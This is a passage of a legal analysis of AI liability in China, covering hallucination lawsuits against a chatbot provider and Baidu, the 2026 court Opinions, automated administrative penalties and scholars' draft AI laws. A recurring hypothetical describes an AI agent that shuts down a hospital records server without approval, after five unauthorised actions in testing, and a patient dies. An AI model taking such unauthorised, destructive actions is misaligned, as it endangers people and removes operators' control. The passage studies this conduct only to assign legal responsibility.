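The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Companies can commit this offence, although they cannot commit the offence of negligently causing death, so it closes part of the gap in negligence law.

Duties found only in the 2023 and 2026 measures do not meet the first requirement, because the measures are agency rules, which rank below administrative regulations. If the companion service ignored an order to add the two-hour reminder, that alone would not be enough, because only the agency's measures require the reminder. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the company defied an order to stop transmitting banned information, which is a duty under the Cybersecurity Law, or broke a duty in the State Council's regulations on protecting minors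 online.

The third requirement protects companies that cannot do what the regulator orders. Under a 2019 judicial interpretation, courts must consider whether the order had a legal basis, whether its demands and deadline were clear and reasonable, and whether the provider was able to comply. An order that a chatbot never again give a false answer would fail this test, because no developer knows how to achieve that. The company could switch off the companion characters, however, so an order to withdraw them until it had tested them would pass.

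The offence therefore avoids much of the difficulty about foreseeability. The regulator has already told the company what the danger is and what to do about it, so the company's later failure looks like a deliberate choice. Because it depends on a prior order, the offence is useless against a sudden disaster such as the hospital case, where no regulator had warned the developer before the patient died. If a company is convicted after paying an administrative fine for the same act, the court deducts that fine from the criminal one.

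### Whether a breach proves negligence

Most breaches never lead to a charge under Article 286-1, but they can still matter when a victim sues or a prosecutor alleges negligence. Chinese law has no general rule that a breach of an AI regulation proves fault. Under Article 1222 of the Civil Code, a hospital that breaks the rules is presumed to be at fault, but AI providers face no such presumption. Article 75 of the Cybersecurity Law provides only that someone who breaks that law and harms others bears civil liability "in accordance with law", so a court still has to apply the ordinary rules on fault and causation.

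How strongly a breach supports a finding of negligence should depend on what the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a user tells a company's companion chatbot about plans for suicide, and the company has never built the warning system that Article 13 of the 2026 measures requires. If the user dies, the breach is strong evidence of negligence, because the rule describes both the danger and the precaution. If the company's only breach were a missing label on an image, that would be much weaker evidence. Besides negligence, the family would have to show that contacting a relative would probably have saved the user.

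An administrative penalty is weaker evidence of negligence than the breach itself. Because Article 33 makes the company prove its innocence, a fine may mean only that the company could not produce enough evidence. If a criminal court then treated the fine as proof of negligence, the defendant would effectively have to disprove guilt. The prosecutor should therefore have to prove negligence separately.

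Scholars disagree more openly about the reverse case, in which the company followed every rule. Wei Chao accepts compliance with production standards as a defence, but Chu Chencheng and Pi Yong do not think meeting a standard is always enough.

Wei's defence is fair to a company that relied on a detailed official standard covering the danger that caused the harm. For chatbots and agents, Chu and Pi have the better argument. The security assessment focuses on the content a model generates, so passing it is little evidence of whether an agent will switch off a server. A filing shows that the regulator received information, but it doesn't prove that the system was safe in every use. Rapid model updates can also make an assessment out of date. This view is consistent with Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions, under which judges weigh the precautions a party took against those that were technically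 possible.

Non-binding official policy may also influence what courts regard as careful. In May 2026, three government bodies published opinions on AI agents. According to Legal 500, the opinions distinguish decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. A provider that ignored this advice would not be breaking the law, but it would have trouble arguing that nobody had thought of asking for approval before a dangerous action.

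### When an agency decides by algorithm

Government agencies use automated systems too, for instance to detect traffic offences, check permit applications and suggest the size of a fine. If such a system makes a mistake, the person affected has to deal with the state instead of a company.

Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law regulates automated monitoring. An agency must have its equipment reviewed legally and technically, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and publish its location. The records must be authentic, clear, complete and accurate, and the agency cannot use them as evidence for a penalty until it has checked them. It must also notify the person promptly and may not restrict their right to respond. Prompt notice helps keep people from unknowingly accumulating fines, as happened to Du Baoliang, a Beijing vegetable seller who discovered in 2005 that a camera had caught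 him 105 times at the same spot, leaving him with 10,500 yuan in fines.

Article 41 lets machines collect evidence, but other articles reserve the decision for people. A penalty is invalid if the body imposing it does not qualify as an administrative authority (Article 38). At least two qualified officers must normally enforce it (Article 42), and under the ordinary procedure the head of the agency examines the findings and makes the decision (Article 57). An AI system therefore cannot legally be the decision-maker for a penalty, even if the official gives its recommendation little thought.

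These articles do not govern permits, benefits and other decisions that are not penalties, and scholars disagree about how far an agency may remove people from making those decisions. Fu Chuangyu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, would allow full automation under conditions that vary with the decision. If the law leaves the agency no choice, as when it must issue a permit to anyone with the right documents, notice and the person's consent can be enough. Systems that apply legal rules directly would generally need authority from the legislature, and systems based on machine learning would need a stricter form of that authority.

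Shi Lidong (2022), in *自动化行政中的人工干预机制*, instead proposes building human intervention into automated administration. Shi studied police use of automated devices and concluded that the machines had come to control officers as well as the public. Liu Xing (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, accepts that software makes decisions more consistent, but warns that officials may come to depend on it and neglect the facts of individual cases. Liu proposes that statutes limit where agencies can use such software.

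Wang Bin of Peking University (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, argues that even in systems that merely follow rules, the private designers who translate the law into code can change its meaning. For example, a statute might let officials excuse a late application "for good reason", while the program rejects every application after midnight. Wang would control who does the translation and make it transparent. For self-learning systems, where nobody has translated a rule into code that a lawyer could check, Wang would rely instead on public participation and scientific testing.

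Shi's demand for human intervention offers stronger protection when a decision requires judgment, but only if the reviewer has time to exercise it. An officer who has to check 2,000 images in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. Fu's approach is more realistic for simple decisions, provided the people affected can easily get mistakes corrected.

Human control can also cause the harm. In 2022 depositors trying to recover their money from rural banks in Henan could not travel because their health codes had turned red. Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024), in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究*, analysed 9,328 social media posts about the affair and found that the public was highly sensitive to algorithmic risk. But local disciplinary authorities found that officials had deliberately ordered the red codes, so blaming the algorithm would have protected the people who misused it.

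### Reasons, review and compensation

Suppose an environmental agency uses AI to analyse readings from a factory's chimney. The system wrongly detects illegal emissions, an official accepts the result, and the agency orders the factory to close for ten days.

Before penalising the factory, the agency must tell it the facts, reasons and legal basis for the penalty and hear its defence (Articles 44 and 45). If the agency skips these steps, it may not make the decision unless the factory waives its right to respond (Article 62). "The system detected a violation" would be a poor reason, because the factory could not answer it. The agency may not have to explain the model's internal workings, since it could rely on the readings themselves and explain why they showed a breach. The agency could therefore defend using AI to find suspicious cases more easily than using it to decide them.

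Song Hualin and Meng Limian (2018), in *人工智能在行政治理中的作用及其法律控制*, argued that the use of AI in government should be subject to due process. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, turns this idea into design requirements. An automated system would have to inform people of their rights and pause at set points so they could give their views. People could refuse an automated decision, and agencies would use audits and human checks to find errors. The right to refuse would be valuable to someone seeking a benefit, but it cannot work the same way for penalties, because anyone facing one, such as a speeding fine, would have a reason to choose the slower process.

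The factory can ask a higher authority to reconsider the decision, or sue. In court, the agency has to prove that its decision was lawful, which helps a claimant who cannot inspect the software. If the agency cannot show that the reading was accurate, it should lose, even if nobody can explain why the system failed.

Under the State Compensation Law, the agency must then pay for harm from an unlawful penalty. The factory need not prove that any official was careless or to blame for the machine's mistake. The agency can recover some or all of the money from an official only if that person acted deliberately or with gross negligence. For a wrongful closure, the factory can claim necessary running costs such as wages and rent, but not its lost profit.

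Su Wen (2024), in *政府自动化决策责任认定的法理逻辑与限度廓清*, argues that the rules on automated decisions are inadequate because the responsible party is hard to identify and the standards for compensation are confused. Su would assign responsibility based on who actually took part in the decision and what the parties agreed, and would give people a right to an explanation. Actual participation is a sensible basis for dividing the cost between an agency and its software supplier. But it should not affect the factory's claim against the agency, because the factory did not choose the supplier and has no contract with it.

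## Civil liability for AI in Chinese courts

Someone harmed by a private company's AI cannot rely on the State Compensation Law and normally has to prove that the company was at fault. Chinese courts have tested the fault requirement in two cases about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The provider won the first and lost the second.

### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

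On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and that he would receive 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After Liang gave it the admissions information from the university's website, it conceded the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. Neither side appealed, according to People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026).

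The promise bound neither the AI system nor the company. An AI system is not a legal subject, so it cannot make a binding promise, and the court held that it cannot be a company's agent, representative or messenger either. The company had not used the model to communicate an offer and had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. A shop would be in a weaker position if its chatbot quoted a refund policy that the shop had written, because the shop would be using the chatbot to communicate its own terms.

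The court also refused to apply strict liability. It classified the chatbot as a service under the 2023 measures on generative AI, so the rules on defective products did not apply. It preferred fault liability for four reasons: a general chatbot has no specific purpose against which to test its quality, its answers are not usually highly dangerous, the provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control them, and strict liability might overburden providers and hold back the industry.

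The first two reasons depend on the service. A system built to calculate drug doses, for example, has a specific purpose, and a wrong answer could kill. The third is more disputed. Cheng Xiao (2026), in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, argues that providers have substantial control over output through the training data, the algorithms and the model itself, though he accepts that this control is incomplete.

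The court set out three duties under fault liability. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them at the time if a question affects something important, such as their safety or property. It must also use the industry's usual methods of making answers more reliable. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model consults documents before answering. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court also counted the company's regulatory filing and security assessment in its favour. The court would expect more of services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

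Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or lost money, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his decision. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the ruling as a precedent, but the court did not have to decide whether a developer is liable when someone acts on a false answer and suffers harm.

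### The lawyer with an invented conviction

In September 2024, the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his name on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Its AI-generated answer falsely stated that a court had sentenced him to three years in prison, alongside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. The invented conviction was for causing an explosion, according to Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026). Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through hotlines, but the accusation never entirely disappeared. He sued for its removal, an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress.

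Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology, and that it was a neutral provider of technical services. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that Baidu was held liable after two rounds of litigation, the second in the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court. That court treated Baidu as the producer and publisher of the answer because its system had actively processed the information and displayed it publicly. Baidu therefore had a higher duty to review content. The plaintiff, Li, won a written apology but no money, because the technology was still at an early stage and Baidu had taken remedial steps. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the decision does not impose strict liability.

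The two judgments are compatible. Liang complained of a purely economic loss. Causing such a loss is not unlawful in itself, so the claim depended on whether the company had breached a duty of care. Li complained of damage to his reputation, which the Civil Code protects directly. A false accusation of crime is also a more serious danger than a mistake about a campus, and easier to recognise. Xu Minchuan, a legal scholar quoted by Legal Daily, argues that Baidu could have guarded against such accusations, so it did not matter whether the company could foresee the particular statement.

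Other experts in the same report suggest checking statements about crime against an authoritative database or several independent sources. This need not be very expensive. If, hypothetically, one answer in 1,000 linked a named person to a crime, a provider giving 1 million answers a day would have to check 1,000 of them.

An apology gives a large company little financial reason to build such a check. Courts have been tougher on some users. In a case the Beijing Internet Court reported in March 2026, a user asked an AI system for a video script about a livestreaming host who had died. The resulting video included the claim that the host's team had pushed the host to keep working against medical advice. The user produced a screen recording to show that the AI had written the script from online articles. But the user had not checked the claims, and had to apologise and pay the host's agency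 some compensation. In another case, which Workers' Daily described, a Hangzhou district court ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for publishing an AI-written article that falsely linked two companies. These users chose to publish the claims, but it is still odd that they had to pay when Baidu did not.

Xu Wei (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages against providers should be low and usually exclude distress, because providers are typically only negligent and each answer reaches few people. Xu also considers apologies unsuitable and proposes that the provider instead send a correction to the users who saw the false content. This might have helped Li more than a written apology, since those users are the most likely to think he is a criminal.

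### How courts judge fault under the 2026 Opinions

The 2026 Opinions, issued three months after news of the Nanjing judgment, made fault-based liability the default for AI cases nationwide without creating new law. Zhao explains that the Supreme People's Court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young. The drafters started work in 2025 and studied past cases, questions from judges and foreign law. They left out issues they could not agree on, such as whether AI-generated works can be copyrighted.

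The table applies each factor in Article 3 to a civil claim by the family of the patient who died after an AI agent shut down a hospital's records server.

| Factor | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Setting | A shutdown in a hospital can kill, so the developer should take more care |
| Autonomy | The agent acted without anyone's approval |
| Transparency | Did the developer tell hospitals about the five unauthorised actions in its tests? |
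| Potential risk and its reach | The same fault could affect all 100 hospitals |
| Precautions taken and technically possible | The developer could have required approval for shutdowns and protected a backup |
| User's ability to foresee and control the harm | A hospital that knew the test results could have limited the agent's access |

Article 3 does not rank these factors or specify whether each one increases or reduces liability. High autonomy could increase a provider's duty, because nobody will catch the system's mistakes, or reduce the provider's fault, because the provider had less control over the result. The first reading is better for safety, since the provider decides how much autonomy to sell. Article 2 partly supports this reading, as it calls on judges to consider how different kinds of model, such as general or specialised and open or closed, vary in the risks they spread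 and how far anyone can control them.

### Liability after a complaint

Article 7 covers generated content that damages someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The victim can notify the provider, giving their real identity and initial evidence. If the provider then does not promptly take measures such as stopping the content, it is liable for the harm. If a user maliciously prompted the content, the user is liable, and the provider may also be liable if it ignores a notice.

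The drafters based this on the rules for internet platforms. Under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, a platform that hosts a defamatory post must act once the victim notifies it. People's Court Daily reports that the drafters saw generative services as very similar to platforms in the parties, values and situations involved. Sun Haoliang explains that they adapted the rule because a generated answer is not a stored post with a web address. The victim therefore need not supply an address, and the provider must stop the model from generating the content or block the prompts that produce it.

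Stopping a model from repeating an accusation is harder than deleting a post. A filter that blocks "Li was convicted" may miss "Li served three years", and a court would have to decide whether a provider had done enough if its model repeated the accusation in different words. Xu Wei would decide whether to compensate for possible repetition based on how likely it is.

The Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft, worried that companies would ignore obvious infringement until somebody complained. It said courts might in such cases apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, known to lawyers as the red flag rule, which makes a platform jointly liable if it knew or should have known about a user's infringement and did nothing. The Opinions have no separate article on the rule, and it does not fit hallucinations well. Nobody was using Baidu to defame Li, so there was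 no user with whom Baidu could be jointly liable, and a court would have to extend the rule to cover the case.

Cheng rejects the comparison with platforms because a platform passes on what its users write, whereas a generative service creates the answer. He therefore treats the answer as the provider's own act and would hold the provider liable for its own negligence, whether or not anyone had complained. The Nanjing court's description of the provider as a producer and publisher is close to his view.

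The disagreement matters most for harm done before a notice. Suppose a client reads about Li's invented conviction on Monday and dismisses him, but Li does not discover the accusation until Friday. Cheng would let Li claim for the lost client if Baidu had been negligent on Monday. If notice were always required, Li could not claim unless a court applied the red flag rule. Article 7 makes a provider liable for ignoring a notice, but it does not clearly excuse carelessness before the notice. A court could therefore judge the earlier period under Article 3, although the drafters' comparison with platforms suggests that they wanted to give providers more protection than that.

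To decide whether a provider was negligent, Cheng would first ask whether it had broken a legal duty meant to keep its output accurate. If not, he would ask what the technology of the time allowed. When a chatbot searches the web, the provider normally needs only to give a genuine link to a source, even if the source is wrong, because it cannot check the whole internet. An invented link, or a quotation that appears nowhere online, shows negligence. Baidu's answer about Li began "according to search results", so Baidu would be negligent under this test if no page reported such a conviction.

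Cheng's approach does not always favour victims. In his view, a false answer shown only to the person it describes does not normally damage their reputation, because nobody else has read it. Li found the accusation himself, so he would need evidence that other people had seen it or probably would. That is easier to show for a public search page than for a private chat.

### Defective products and free code

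Strict liability still applies to defective products. Sun distinguishes AI built into physical products, such as automated cars, from generative AI, which mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. Product liability covers AI in physical products, and courts decide whether a product is defective by considering its nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how far the user controls it. Generative AI normally falls under fault liability. Even in medicine and finance, Sun writes, a higher risk raises the provider's duty of care but does not make liability strict.

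The hospital agent falls between these categories. It has no physical body, but it does more than provide information, and its action led to a death. Sun's reason for fault liability is therefore weak for agents that can operate important equipment. A court might still apply fault liability, because no statute clearly treats such software as a product.

Even under strict liability, a warning can defeat a claim. *Product Liability and Safety* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a case in Taizhou about an automatic braking system that could not detect certain objects. The manual clearly explained the limitation, so the court found no unreasonable danger and no defect. Warnings also helped the chatbot company in Hangzhou. But a warning mainly protects the people who receive it, and the patient in the hospital case would never have seen the agent's manual.

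The Opinions are more lenient towards open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. Courts consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the safety measures taken and how much the supplier disclosed. According to People's Court Daily, a supplier may avoid liability entirely if it gives away code modules and publicly explains their functions and security risks. The law professor Shen Weixing defends this relief in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), arguing that the code is free and its supplier cannot control what others build with it. Wu (2026) also supports an exemption for non-commercial, fully open-source AI in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, while accepting that openness may increase misuse.

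These reasons are convincing for a small piece of code, but less so for the weights of an advanced model, because precautions before release matter more when the developer has no control afterwards. Requiring disclosure also encourages developers to describe a danger, but not necessarily to reduce it. The provision is in the intellectual property part of the Opinions and refers to code modules, so it is uncertain whether courts would extend it to model weights or to claims for personal injury.

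### When the company holds the records

A claimant who must prove fault needs evidence, and the company usually has it. Sun explains that courts can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain. If a company controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court can presume that what the other side says is true. Under Article 17, judges must also explain to the parties what they need to prove and use experts and technical investigators when the case requires them.

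Copyright owners get more help with proof. An owner has to show that the AI system generated the disputed work and that the work is substantially similar to the owner's. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. Li Jian, the senior judge quoted in Liu Yan's report, justifies this by saying that outsiders cannot get such evidence. The family in the hospital case had the same problem but could not use the copyright rule.

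The threat of a presumption works only if records exist. A developer that never logged its agent's actions has nothing to withhold, although a court could treat the lack of logs as a failure to take precautions. A victim should save the original answer, because the model may not repeat it. When AI-generated content is used as evidence, judges consider how the prompts affected it and whether repeated tests give consistent results. If a false accusation appears in one answer in 50, there is about an 82 per cent chance that none of ten new attempts will reproduce it.

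### Fault, presumed fault or strict liability

Wu defends fault as the general rule because it lets courts examine what each party did. In Wu's view, calling an AI activity "high-risk" does not by itself justify strict liability, and legislators should be cautious about presuming fault. Wu would help victims by requiring companies to be transparent and having courts order them to disclose evidence. Wu also would not let a provider escape liability merely because a user directly caused the harm.

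In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) proposes presuming fault when a company that processes personal information generates false information about someone, and applying ordinary fault liability in other cases. This is compatible with Article 3 of the Opinions, which preserves presumptions in existing statutes, including the one in the Personal Information Protection Law. If a court regarded the fabricated conviction attributed to Li as a misuse of his personal information, Baidu would have to prove that it had been careful, and Li would not have to find out how the model worked.

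Zhu also proposes a rule for cases where nobody can tell whether the provider or the user caused the false information. He borrows it from Article 1254 of the Civil Code, on objects thrown from buildings. If nobody can identify who threw the object, the occupants who might have done so share the compensation, except those who can prove they did not. Under Zhu's rule, the provider and the user would both contribute. This would help the victim, but it could be unfair to a user who had asked an innocent question and had no record of it. Providers are more likely to have logs showing what happened.

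Some jurists would go further and apply strict product liability to generative AI. A senior judge at the Hangzhou Internet Court rejects this in a comment published with People's Court Daily's report. The judge argues that an ordinary product has fixed functions and risks, whereas each AI answer is unique and no one can fully reproduce it. Strict liability could also discourage innovation, while decisions about fault would gradually build standards of care.

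The last point is an advantage of fault liability, but fault is also harder for victims to prove when each answer is unique. The fear of excessive liability may be exaggerated, because a claimant under strict liability would still have to prove harm and causation. Liang could prove neither, so he would have lost under strict liability as well.

Strict liability would also make providers pay for accidents that reasonable care does not prevent. Suppose precautions reduced the hospital agent's dangerous shutdowns from one every 500 days to one every 5,000. Under fault liability, the victims of the remaining accidents would bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the provider would pay, so it would have to consider whether the agent was worth selling to hospitals. The case for strict liability, which only legislators could introduce, is therefore stronger for agents that can kill or injure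 people than for chatbots that sometimes describe a campus incorrectly.

### Harm that happens before anyone can complain

Notice is useful when harm continues or is likely to happen again. Baidu could have spared Li much of the damage by acting fully on his first complaint. Courts can provide faster relief by issuing injunctions to protect personality rights, as Article 8 of the Opinions explains. For example, a woman who finds AI-generated sexual images of herself online can ask a court to order the user, the platform and the AI provider to act before the damage becomes irreparable. Shen points out that relief at the end of a lawsuit often comes too late, because AI makes such harm easy to cause and quick to spread.

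But victims can complain only if they know about the danger in time, and the patient in the hospital case had no chance to do so. Personality rights under the Civil Code include life and health, so a provider might argue that Article 7 applies even when a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a drug. If courts required notice in such a case, no provider would be liable for the first death its system caused, however careless the provider had been. CTILS leaves open what extra safeguards courts should require when hallucinations could cause mental harm or death, especially among children and other vulnerable users.

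A first accident can warn the developer, but the warning comes too late for the first victim. Some harms, such as a large cyberattack, may also be so severe that nobody should wait for a first case. In such cases, courts would have to judge the pre-release testing and safeguards under Article 3, and the family could succeed without showing that anyone had complained.

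## How Chinese legal scholarship reaches lawmakers and courts

Many alternatives to ordinary fault liability, such as Liu Ruishuang's presumed fault for medical AI and Pi Yong's new offence for carmakers, exist only in academic writing. To turn them into law, scholars would have to persuade legislators, regulators or judges. Chinese scholars have good access to all three groups, but showing that they have changed AI law is much harder.

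### Access to lawmakers, regulators and judges

In its legislative plan for 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress committed to working more closely with the China Law Society, leading think tanks and research institutes, and to using more of their research.

Some academics also make law. Zhou Guangquan was a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee in the congress that sat from 2018 to 2023. The committee reviews bills and proposes changes before the vote. Zhou thinks a low-degree danger is foreseeable enough for criminal negligence. But he published his theory of AI negligence in July 2026, so his committee service in that congress is not evidence that legislators accept it.

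Regulators meet scholars at conferences and publish drafts for public comment. According to BNU Law School's *Build a Clean Cyberspace with Good Laws and Sound Governance* (2025), two bureaus of the Cyberspace Administration organised a forum on internet law with Beijing Normal University in June 2025. Consultation can lead to large changes. Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes how the generative AI rules, very strict in the April 2023 draft, had become much friendlier to innovation by July. Academic criticism may have contributed, but so may the involvement of other government bodies. The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final rules, including the state planning agency and the science and industry ministries, and they had their own reasons to protect the industry.

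Judges can use scholarship more directly. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court told them they may support their reasoning with prevailing academic views, although the judgment must rest on law. But there is often no prevailing view on AI to cite. Doctrine can also spread without citation, as Zhou found with objective attribution theory. Commentary on a decided case, such as the Hangzhou ruling on the chatbot's promise, may affect later rulings.

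Scholars can also draft a whole statute, as two groups have done for AI.

### Two drafts of an AI law

The Model Law came out of a research project on AI ethics review and regulation at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. Version 1.0 appeared in August 2023 and is translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Version 2.0 was out by 2024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote the other draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Six of its seven drafters were university lawyers, and the seventh was an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry. The table compares this draft with version 1.0 of the Model Law.

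| | Model Law 1.0 (2023) | Zhang and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Permit to develop or provide anything on a "negative list"; filing for other AI (Articles 23, 24 and 44) | Licence only where another law or regulation requires it (49); registration of critical AI (53) |
| Ordinary AI | Developer or provider that breached its duties pays unless it disproves fault (66) | Provider that breached its duties pays (85) |
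| High-risk AI | Same rule | Provider of critical AI pays unless it disproves fault (85) |
| Users | No separate rule | Liable if at fault (86) |
| Misuse by a user | No separate rule on damages | Provider shares liability if it ignores a notice, or knew or should have known and did not act (87) |
| Foundation models | Risk management and outside supervision (43) | Provider shares liability for illegal uses it knew or should have known about and did not act on, unless the model is open-source (90) |
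| Free, open-source AI | No exemption | Outside the law altogether (95) |
| Punitive damages | None | In serious cases, for knowingly leaving a significant safety risk (89) |
| Largest fine | 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue (61) | 50 million yuan or 5 per cent (82) |
| Effective compliance programme | Can avoid an administrative penalty or prosecution (69) | Can reduce or remove administrative and criminal penalties (93) |

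The Model Law's most distinctive feature is its negative list. A company would need a permit before it began to develop a listed system, whereas the 2023 rules on generative AI mostly do not cover development. Applicants would need, among other things, a Chinese citizen in charge, specialist staff for safety and human supervision, and an emergency plan. The regulator would normally have 45 days to decide and could extend that by ten days. The company would have to apply again if a technical improvement changed the risks, so a developer that made such improvements every month could have a new version ready before the regulator had decided on the last one. The burden is hard to judge because the Model Law leaves the contents of the list to the regulator.

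The drafts' civil liability rules differ more than they appear to. Under Article 66 of the Model Law, a developer or provider that breaches its duties and causes damage is liable "unless the developer or provider can prove that they are not at fault". The victim apparently has to show a breach before the burden of proof shifts. Zhang and colleagues do not require this for critical AI, whose provider is liable if it "cannot prove that it is not at fault". For other AI, a provider is liable if it "has failed to fulfill its obligations under this Law", and their draft does not expressly allow the defence that it was careful. Both drafts would thus largely treat breaking an AI regulation as proof of fault, which current law does not do.

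The family in the hospital case would do better under the 2024 draft than under the Model Law. The draft classes AI with a significant impact on people's lives as critical, and an agent that can shut down a hospital's records server probably qualifies. The family would need to show only that the agent caused the death, and the company would have to prove that it had taken proper care. That would be difficult if it had kept quiet about the five unauthorised actions in its tests, because it would have breached Article 55, which requires providers of critical AI to disclose promptly any safety risk they find. Under the Model Law, the family would first have to identify a breached duty, such as the duty in Article 34 to remedy security defects on discovery. Proving that breach would be harder if the company argued that five harmless errors were not a defect.

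The result could change completely if the developer gave the agent away. Article 95 of the 2024 draft excludes free, open-source AI from the whole law, so the family would have to rely on the Civil Code. This fits badly with Article 50, which treats foundation models above a certain scale as critical however their developers release them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Merits & Tree describe as the largest open-source model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Depending on what counts as "free", the draft might regulate a much smaller paid model more heavily than Kimi K3. The exemption protects volunteers who share code, but it would be safer if it didn't cover models large enough to count as critical.

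### The official AI law

The government has not published a draft AI law of its own. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the next Five-Year Plan called for better AI laws, regulations and policies.

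The resulting plan, for 2026 to 2030, contains more on AI safety than any earlier one. The newsletter aisafetychina (2026) reports in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* that the plan calls for better laws and ethics guidelines, stronger algorithm filing and security assessment, and risk management throughout a system's life. The plan's only examples of dangers are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The newsletter concluded in March 2026 that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent, partly because the Standing Committee had promised little more than legislative research, in almost the same words as a year earlier.

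The Standing Committee's 2026 plan supports that judgement. It schedules 34 bills for review, none of them an AI law. It lists the "healthy development" of AI only as a preparatory project, which officials are to research and draft and legislators will take up if circumstances allow. The 2025 plan treated AI the same way. Preparatory projects can move quickly, however. The same sentence of the 2026 plan mentions online violence, and by 29 July the Cyberspace Administration had published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers AI-enabled abuse, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

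The executive seems more eager than the legislature for an AI law. The State Council's plan for 2026 aims to speed up comprehensive AI legislation and improve the law on data, computing power and algorithms, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On 31 July the state planning agency promised faster work on the AI law. After the agency held another briefing on 3 November, Caixin reported that China would speed up basic, comprehensive legislation but still had no unified AI statute. Three days later the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and adopted several laws, none of them on AI according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Legislators normally read a bill three times, so an AI law looks unlikely before the second half of 2027.

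Narrower drafts have appeared in the meantime. They include the chapter on automated vehicles and the AI regulations that Xiamen and Hangzhou each published in July 2026. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Liaowang magazine, describes local laws like these as exploratory steps toward later national rules on AI safety.

In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defend this order, with rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready. They argue that a single law would tend to be too general for industries with very different risks. But they also call the allocation of liability a critical gap. Existing sector rules may not cover a patient harmed by a general-purpose agent, for example. Wang Yi (2026), also at the academy, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*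 that rules scattered across many laws leave some risks uncovered and regulate others twice. She wants one dedicated law built around trust.

### A notice rule that may have come from scholars

The notice rule for generative AI is the best candidate for an academic idea that became official. If someone uses an AI service to infringe another person's rights, Article 87 of the 2024 draft lets the victim notify the provider, giving initial evidence and their true identity. The provider must then take measures such as blocking prompts. Two and a half years later, the 2026 Opinions adopted a very similar procedure, under which a provider can also comply by blocking prompts.

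It is plausible that the draft influenced the Opinions, since the dates fit and prompt blocking is a fairly specific detail. But Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the platform rule that the court's drafters adapted, already required initial evidence and true identity, and anyone else adapting it to chatbots might have thought of blocking prompts. The rules also differ in scope, since Article 87 is about users who misuse a service, while the Opinions also cover a model that generates a false accusation by itself. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if the court had named the draft or consulted the scholars who wrote it on this point.

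Another possible case of scholarly influence is relief from liability for companies that take precautions. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI. Yicai reported that under the draft, an AI company that has complied with the law and taken reasonable and necessary measures could cite this as a factual basis for reducing or removing its liability. Both scholars' drafts also reward compliance, as Yu Chong had proposed in 2019. But the scholars wanted to reward a working compliance programme, and the 2024 draft also requires the company to cooperate with investigators and accept its punishment. The data agency's clause is closer to existing law, under which a careful company is usually not at fault, so the clause may matter most where liability does not depend on fault.

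### Presumed fault, which the court did not adopt

Both groups of scholars wanted to shift the burden of proof to AI companies, at least in some cases. The Supreme People's Court instead kept ordinary fault liability as the default in its Opinions.

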